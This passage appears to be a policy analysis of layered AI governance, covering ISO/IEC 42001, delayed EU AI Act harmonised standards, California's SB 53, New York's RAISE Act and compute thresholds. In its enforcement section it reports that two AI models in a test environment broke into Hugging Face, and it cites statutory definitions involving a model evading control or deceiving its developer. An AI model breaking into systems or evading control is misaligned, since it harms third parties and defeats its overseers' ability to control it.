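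Defenders can answer that the standard's generality is why it survives change. For example, a requirement to reassess risks after a significant change applied to chatbots and still applies to agents. Annex B offers some evidence for this view, because its more detailed descriptions of technology have started to become outdated. Its examples of tasks for judging an AI system in use are classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction, which all come from traditional machine learning and don't cover what an agent does, such as booking a courier.

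As with the NIST framework, durability alone is a weak defence of the standard. Its value depends on what an auditor can hold against a company. Suppose a developer requires models to score below a cut-off of 60 per cent before release, then releases one that scores 70. That breaks the developer's own release requirements, and clause 10.2 requires it to correct the problem and consider the cause. But if the developer first raises the cut-off to 80 and a manager accepts the extra risk, the auditor has much less to object to. The auditor can ask whether the new cut-off is appropriate, but the standard contains no number to compare it with.

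The certificate thus makes it harder for a company to ignore its rules, but not much harder to weaken them. The duty of continual improvement in Clause 10.1 does not solve this problem, because it applies to the management system. A company might satisfy it with better records or faster audits even if its models became more dangerous.

A company can add a technical assessment to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes one option, a catalogue of detailed criteria for assessing a single AI application, published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. *CEDAR-42001* similarly adds a separate diagnosis to each audit finding without changing the original verdict. Specialists could then revise the technical part without reopening the management standard, which requires neither addition.

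### Certified developers and the quality of audits

Certification is voluntary. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, says evidence on adoption is thin because accredited certification only began in 2024–2025.

Some prominent AI companies were among the first to obtain certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four of its services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own certification in January 2025. Clause 4.3 lets each organisation set the boundaries of its management system, so a certificate for one product may not cover the company's other products or its most capable model. A buyer has to read the scope of a certificate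 before relying on it.

Both companies obtained their certificates before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for auditors of AI management systems. Until then, auditors worked under the general requirements for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee behind the new standard, says auditors need specialised knowledge and clear rules to judge how an organisation manages AI. The early audits were not necessarily poor, but the committee evidently thought the general requirements were not enough.

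The new rules should make audits more competent and consistent, but they are less likely to remove the auditor's commercial incentive to be lenient, since companies choose and pay their own certifiers. Outsiders also have difficulty judging an audit, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a company to publish its statement of applicability or its internal audit results. The gap between annual visits is another problem for frontier developers, because a company that releases a new model every few months may release several in that time.

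## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and their harmonised standards

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide how much risk to accept, but the EU AI Act does not leave that choice to companies that sell high-risk AI systems. The Act also separates the layers more deliberately than most AI rules do. The law sets the aims, and specialists later write the technical documents that supply the detail.

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second covers AI safety components in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that need an outside safety assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which a Code of Practice explains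 in more detail.

### From essential requirement to presumption of conformity

The EU has regulated products such as toys in this way since the 1980s. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, first pass a law with essential requirements, which describe the result a product must achieve but not the technical means. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* uses the term "essential requirements" for Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure.

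The Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards that supply the detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts with experts from companies, universities and civil society. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments and vote. A second, formal vote normally follows.

Finally, the European Commission assesses the finished standard. If the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, as it explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The standard then brings a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the essential requirements, as far as the standard covers them (Springlex, *Article 40 Harmonised standards and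 standardisation deliverables*, 2024).

A provider may meet the requirements without following the harmonised standard, but it then has to show that its own solution is good enough, and an authority may disagree. The choice matters more for some biometric systems, because a provider that applies harmonised standards may assess its own system, while one that has no standards to apply must pay an outside assessor.

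### Human oversight, from article to draft

Article 14 requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, the person in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

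An engineer cannot build much from the oversight requirement alone. She needs to know how quickly a recruiter must be able to step in, whether a weekly check of rejected applications counts as oversight, and how to tell whether recruiters simply accept the ranking they see.

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, addresses these questions. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on reaction time, testing for automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and continuous monitoring. It also has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state, so the draft follows the article almost word for word.

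Another clause deals with cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. This is common with AI agents, which can finish a series of actions before anyone has read the first. The drafters of the standard can work out what overseeing an agent involves, so Parliament and the Council did not have to amend Article 14 to cover agents.

Article 14(5) of the Act, however, sets a number that one would expect to find in a standard, evidently because the legislators did not want to leave it to engineers. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone may act on it.

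JTC 21 reorganised the draft several times. In December 2025, *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from Spain's AI agency AESIA, still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, transparency and human oversight had moved to a new Part 3, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the Serbian standards body ISS. By July, each of the three subjects had its own part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) invited German comments on the oversight draft until 7 October.

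The standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. A single draft covered both, and its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project pages now list a separate standard for each, both with a start date of 4 August 2026.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The first standard that JTC 21 finished for the Act, EN 18286, concerns the provider's organisation. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers to run. JTC 21 wrote this standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which had been available since December 2023 and looked like an obvious candidate.

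ISO/IEC 42001 holds a company to its own risk criteria, while Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act, including a compliance strategy, monitoring of products after sale and reporting of serious incidents to authorities. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the European draft standard means compliance. A company could keep its ISO certificate with a risk tolerance that the Act does not allow. It would not have to start from scratch, because an annex to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) compares the draft with ISO/IEC 42001.

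It is debatable how much legal protection EN 18286 gives. Article 40's presumption of conformity for high-risk systems applies to the section of the Act that ends with Article 15, but Article 17 is in the next section. Smith says the standard is intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, whereas CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says only that it gives companies "a clearer route" to demonstrating conformity.

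### Who can change each layer

| Layer | Who changes it | Main check on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements and application dates | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | The full legislative procedure |
| List of high-risk uses in Annex III | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can block the act |
| Common specifications | Commission, by implementing act | Allowed only if suitable standards are missing |
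| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | Commission decides whether to cite each new edition |

A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission can use one to add a new use of AI to Annex III if that use is as dangerous as those already listed and falls within one of the annex's existing broad areas. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

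The Commission can also remove a use from the high-risk list, but only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Unlike NIST's and ISO's revision rules, the Act treats additions and removals differently. In principle, this makes the rules harder to weaken than to update, but in practice it depends on how someone judges the overall level of protection.

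The Commission can write common specifications as a substitute for harmonised standards if, for example, CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline or do not adequately address fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, these specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. Providers that do not follow them must justify their alternative. The Commission repeals the specifications once harmonised standards are available.

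CEN and CENELEC can revise a standard whenever their members agree. But the Commission cites a particular edition, so a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed it too.

### The standards miss their dates

The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) dates from December 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. The Commission adopted the request in May 2023 and asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. That deadline would have given providers 15 months to use the standards before most high-risk rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. No standard was ready in time, and in 2025 the Commission revised its request to match the final Act.

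The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the planned date of 12 February 2025. In October 2025, with six drafts badly delayed, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. A small group of experts would finish the six drafts. If a standard's enquiry went well, it could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

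EN 18286 was the first of these standards to complete the process, which took almost exactly two years. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) dates the project's approval to 16 October 2024, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October.

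Other drafts reached public enquiry in May 2026, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity.

| Subject | Standard or draft | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Citation took effect on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
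| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry closed on 14 July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German comment period closed on 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Planned EN 18229-4 and EN 18229-5 | Separate projects began on 4 August 2026 |

If the accuracy and robustness standards take as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite them in about August 2028. They may go faster, since JTC 21 can reuse the earlier joint draft, but neither can meet the target of late 2026.

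### The law waits for the standards

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package of changes to EU digital laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

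In the recitals, which set out the reasons for a law, Parliament and the Council cite the late arrival of standards. They also cite delays in setting up national authorities, so finished standards might not have been enough to keep the original date. They say that common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards, were late too, perhaps because the Commission would have faced the same technical questions with fewer experts.

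One objection to the delay is that providers never strictly needed the standards, because Articles 14 and 15 had been final since 2024 and a company could have documented its own solution. According to the recitals, complying without the standards would have cost much more, and member states might have applied the rules unevenly. These concerns are reasonable for a small company selling one hiring tool, but less so for a large one with its own compliance department.

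The Commission had first proposed to tie the law's dates to the standards. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and to Annex I systems 12 months after. The dates in December 2027 and August 2028 were originally only the latest possible ones, but Parliament and the Council made them fixed.

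Under the Commission's version, late standards would have automatically delayed the law, until those final dates at the latest. Some of the experts writing the standards work for companies that the law will bind, so they may have had an incentive to work slowly. Fixed dates weaken any such incentive. But if the accuracy standard is not ready in December 2027, providers will have to comply without it or legislators will have to delay the rules again.

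The delay weakens the rules by making a commitment easier to meet, and its effect will continue after the new dates. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The company in the example could launch its hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it under the exemption as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Few software companies will want to keep a design that fixed for long, but the exemption gives them a reason to postpone improvements.

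The essential requirements hardly changed. Parliament and the Council kept the wording of Articles 14 and 15 and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which started to apply on 2 December 2026. They also relaxed some other duties. For example, companies used to have to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), which argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gave itself more time.

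This partly supports the layering hypothesis, since the aims stayed the same while dates and duties changed. Contrary to the hypothesis, however, the law changed faster than the standards were written. Parliament and the Council amended it in about eight months, while EN 18286 took two years and most of the other standards are still unfinished. Agreeing on a postponement is much easier than writing a standard, so the comparison doesn't show that legislation is generally faster. But a technical standard is only easy to update once it exists, and writing the first edition can take longer than amending the law. The legal effect of a harmonised standard also adds steps, because national bodies have to vote on it and the Commission has to assess it.

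### Why the standards were late

A late start is the easiest explanation to document, since the quality management project began 17 months after the Commission's request. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. JTC 21 therefore had to write more of the material itself. The Commission also adopted the first request about seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, so early drafters were writing standards for a law that could still change.

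Consensus also takes time. CEN and CENELEC describe participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation, and each additional group can raise objections that the drafters must resolve. CEN and CENELEC did not explain the delay when they announced the emergency measures, but a smaller drafting group and one fewer vote are ways to speed up a slow procedure. Review outside the committee may also have delayed the work. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), JTC 21 finished its risk management draft and sent it to the Commission in December 2025, but the public enquiry did not begin until May.

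Unsettled science may also have slowed the standards. Engineers have agreed ways to measure the strength of a lift cable, but not the robustness of a system that answers open-ended questions. International work offered limited help. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed ISO/IEC standards on evaluating language systems, testing AI and handling the risks of generative AI as under development. The unsettled science may well explain why the accuracy and robustness standards are last. It is a poor explanation for why the logging draft was 15 months late too, because recording what a system did is fairly ordinary engineering. The late start and the procedure probably account for more of the overall delay.

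### Private bodies and fundamental rights

Critics object to using harmonised standards to settle questions that are political as well as technical, because the private committees that write the standards are unelected. Suppose the hiring tool is accurate overall but wrongly rejects women more often than men. JTC 21 is drafting a standard on measuring and managing bias, prEN 18283. If it specifies which error rates a provider must compare and how large a difference is acceptable, the committee will in effect decide how much unequal treatment the law allows.

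Defenders reply that the committee is open and that the Commission makes the final decision on its standards. Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses have a recognised role in European standardisation, and JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC reports that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that neglects fundamental rights, and courts can still decide what the Act means.

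These safeguards are real but uneven. Only the national standards bodies vote, and a company can spare an engineer for years of meetings more easily than a charity can. The Commission's review comes late, when rejecting a standard would mean another delay. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. Yet the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards in that case. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

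The emergency measures make the problem worse. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, a civil rights group's objection may not be addressed until the second edition, when providers have already been relying on the first edition for their presumption of conformity.

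## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

The EU delayed its high-risk rules largely because the standards behind them were unfinished. A legislature can avoid that wait by requiring developers to have a safety framework and listing the subjects it must cover, while letting each developer choose its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. Schuett and colleagues recommended much the same approach for capability thresholds in 2024. The EU now uses this approach for the most capable general-purpose models, and California and New York each have a statute based on it.

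The obvious drawback is that a company that writes its own obligations can also rewrite them.

### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The experts who drafted the detailed rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

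Those rules are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies choose whether to sign the code. Signing is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, and a company that does not sign has to comply in some other way.

A signatory must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and confirm it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The framework describes and justifies the developer's criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers, and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. In the biological weapons example, the developer would have to explain why a tier starts where it does and estimate when one of its models will reach that tier.

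The framework also covers when the company will run lighter tests during development, how it will update the document, whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, and who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this last requirement, which separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee, monitor and check how they manage it.

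The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires "large frontier developers" to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. These are companies that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and that, with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1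 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or certain crimes carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights, and managing the risks of models the company uses only internally. The law sets no minimum for any of these topics. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

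New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same companies and topics, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. This could give New York a better case against a developer whose framework is vague.

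In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation, although a state could count several violations.

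Both statutes became weaker as they were revised. The California Legislature cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million late in the process. It also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. But it strengthened one provision, lowering the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the original duties, but the final text does not require one.

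### Duties on revision

The table compares what each set of rules requires when a developer reviews or changes its framework.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Assessment at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market | Review at least once a year |
| Earlier review | When the company has reasonable grounds to think the framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined | No general trigger, but the framework must describe any the company uses |
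| Explanation of changes | Changelog stating how and why, for every update | Justification, for material modifications |
| Who receives the new text, and when | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming it | The public, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days |

The Code's yearly assessment is more demanding than the states' review. The company must assess whether the framework suits the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also record each time it failed to follow the framework and why, and plan remedies if there is a risk of further failures.

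An incident at one company can also trigger an assessment at another. The Code's examples of grounds for an early assessment include serious incidents and near misses involving "similar models", if they probably indicate that a company's own risks are unacceptable. This addresses obsolescence because a company may have to reconsider its framework when another company's model does something the framework did not anticipate.

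The state laws do better on publicity because anyone can read a changed framework and the reason for it, whereas the Code's revision measures send the text to the AI Office. But SB 53 does not define a "material" change, so the developer first judges whether it must publish an explanation. It then has 30 days to do so. A company could raise its cut-off on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. It would have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessment by the time of release, but until 31 March readers could compare that summary only with the old framework.

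### How the rules themselves can change

The Code is easier to update than the Act because it is not legislation. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code, especially as standards emerge. The drafters' statement recommends that the AI Office keep issuing guidance on how to comply in light of new developments, and that emergency updates to the Code be limited to "very rare and exceptional cases". For example, the Commission's report on risk responsibilities interprets a short measure as a detailed checklist without amending the Code.

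In California, changing these rules requires the legislature to amend the statute. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. This should help the law keep covering the right companies. But no one has a similar duty to review the ten topics, which could also go out of date.

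New York gave more power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and add reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, require developers to list each change to a commitment. From 2028, it must also report yearly to the governor and legislature, including any changes to the law it recommends.

The federal government could override both state laws. National Law Review reports that President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and New York went ahead. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law is in tension with the administration's efforts to replace state rules with comprehensive federal legislation. In the autumn, Trump also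 laid out a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies had begun working to adopt by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A voluntary framework does not displace state law either, but Congress could later model an overriding statute on one.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The second exception is unusual because it could let an agency set aside part of a state safety law through the terms of an AI purchase.

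California was more careful about incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal rule stops meeting that standard, the office must withdraw its permission.

### Separate documents for compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by publishing compliance documents alongside their voluntary frameworks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework accompanies its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework accompanies its Preparedness Framework.

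Separate documents let a company state precisely what it accepts as a legal obligation while keeping a more experimental voluntary policy. But a company could also move its firmest promises into the voluntary document and argue that the state cannot enforce them. That argument might fail in California, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which describes the voluntary documents too. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. No court has yet ruled on how far either provision applies to a voluntary policy.

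Splitting the text also makes revisions harder to follow. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' accounts of the changes. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Its changelog lists each change, which is more than SB 53 requires, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list. Zhu also found that commitments on security audits had moved from the Responsible Scaling Policy to a compliance document, and that Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the connection. Someone who read only the policy could easily conclude that Anthropic had dropped the commitments.

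Microsoft used to review its framework every six months. It now does so every twelve, citing its regulatory obligations. The Code and the state laws require a review at least once a year, but they allow more frequent ones. The legal minimum therefore seems to have given Microsoft a reason to do less than it had promised voluntarily. The practical loss may be small if the company also reviews the framework after important events, but an extra six months between reviews is a long time in AI.

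### Can a developer rewrite its way out?

A developer could raise its biology cut-off from 60 to 80 per cent in order to release a model that scores 70, as it could with an ISO certificate. The law requires the developer to follow the published framework that contains the cut-off, but the release complies once the framework has changed.

The state laws limit this in two ways. The developer must keep covering all ten topics, and it must publish the change with a justification. The first requirement does little here, since a framework with a cut-off of 80 describes a capability threshold just as fully as one with a cut-off of 60. The second is a stronger limit, because employees, journalists and investors can read the justification and object to it. But the laws don't require the justification to be a good one, so "Our competitors have already released similar models" would be enough if it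 were true.

Zhu's results suggest that the duty to justify changes has not yet made revisions easier to follow. He counted a change as silent if the developer's account failed to identify both the commitment and the direction in which it moved. In three revisions from before SB 53 took effect, 60 per cent of material changes were silent, compared with 67 per cent in five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused, and one of the later ones was by Naver, a South Korean company. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. Still, one would expect this result from the wording of the statute, because a company can truthfully explain why it made its safeguards more flexible without listing the promises it removed.

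A developer may be able to change a threshold without changing its framework. SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach to thresholds, but not to give their exact values. If the framework says only that "biologists set a suitable cut-off for each test", the developer can keep the number in an internal document and raise it from 60 to 80 without changing any public text.

Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage vague wording, because it is harder to show that a vague promise was broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks and found that most already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. The paper also notes that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. The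 penalties had not yet taken effect, so the vague language cannot be a response to them, but they give companies little reason to remove it.

The objection is much weaker against the EU rules. Under SB 53, a company's duty to manage risk comes mostly from its own framework, so the company can change the duty by changing the framework. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk regardless of what their frameworks contain. The AI Office could ask for the 70 per cent result, test the model itself and decide that the developer's safeguards are inadequate, even though the model is below the new cut-off. The Code also requires each framework to stay at least state of the art, so a signatory cannot simply choose an easier method that other companies have abandoned.

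If the leading developers all loosen their cut-offs, the state of the art may loosen too, which would weaken that last protection. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that measure their risk relative to competitors. The AI Office can challenge a cut-off only if it has staff who understand the test. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

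### Enforcement so far

In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its new powers, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models running in a test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

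According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told providers to get their models under control and said the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall them in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports these remarks and notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Requests and warnings may push companies to improve their frameworks, but they do not specify how strict a framework has to be.

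California has gone further, though perhaps not under SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September, in an investigation that covers the Hugging Face incident. The state sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The department's opening summary of the case does not mention SB 53. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of deceptive statements about safety and of public nuisance, a doctrine far older than SB 53.

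The wording of SB 53 may help explain this. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. A model that escapes control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, causes harm on the catastrophic scale, or deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company could easily meet none of these conditions. New York will require reports within 72 hours but uses the same definition, so the same incidents would not have to be reported there either.

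A breach of the revision duty would be simpler to prove than a breach of the framework itself. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes and weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments. If SB 53 covers xAI and this document is its legal framework, the company probably had to publish a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General would need to show only that the changes were material and the justification was missing, not that any model was dangerous.

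## Compute thresholds and capability tests

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules on systemic risk apply only to developers whose models exceed a size limit, which legislators set as a number of arithmetic operations. These developers must assess what their models can do, mostly through tests. The limits and the tests are both technical standards, and they tend to become outdated.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

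Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, so legislators use it as a proxy for risk. Under the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, as National Law Review explains, and New York's law uses the same threshold. Illinois passed a third state law in July 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two.

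The higher number comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A federal export rule from the same month also put requirements on models above 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, but the 10^26 threshold is still in use.

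In 2023, a threshold of 10^25 training operations covered GPT-4 and a handful of other models, while a threshold of 10^26 covered none. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the leading model for most of that year. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the choice legislators faced about where to set a threshold. A threshold above the current frontier applies only to models with new abilities, which are hard to predict. A threshold at the frontier may cover some models that are already dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious option but may burden developers of harmless models.

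### Who may change the numbers

The EU's compute threshold sets only a default classification. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of business users, and a provider above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act.

California considered a similar power but did not adopt it. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. An early draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

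There is a case for this, because the definition decides which companies the law covers, and an official who can lower the threshold can also raise it until the law covers nobody. But layering is meant to keep fast-aging rules easy to change, and California has put the part of SB 53 that ages fastest in the layer that is slowest to change.

### How many models exceed them

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* put the number above 10^26 at two in April 2025. It forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028.

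Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record. It projected that about 30 of them would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one), and more than 200 by 2030. If the central projection was right, SB 53's 10^26 threshold now covers about as many notable models as the EU's threshold did in early 2025.

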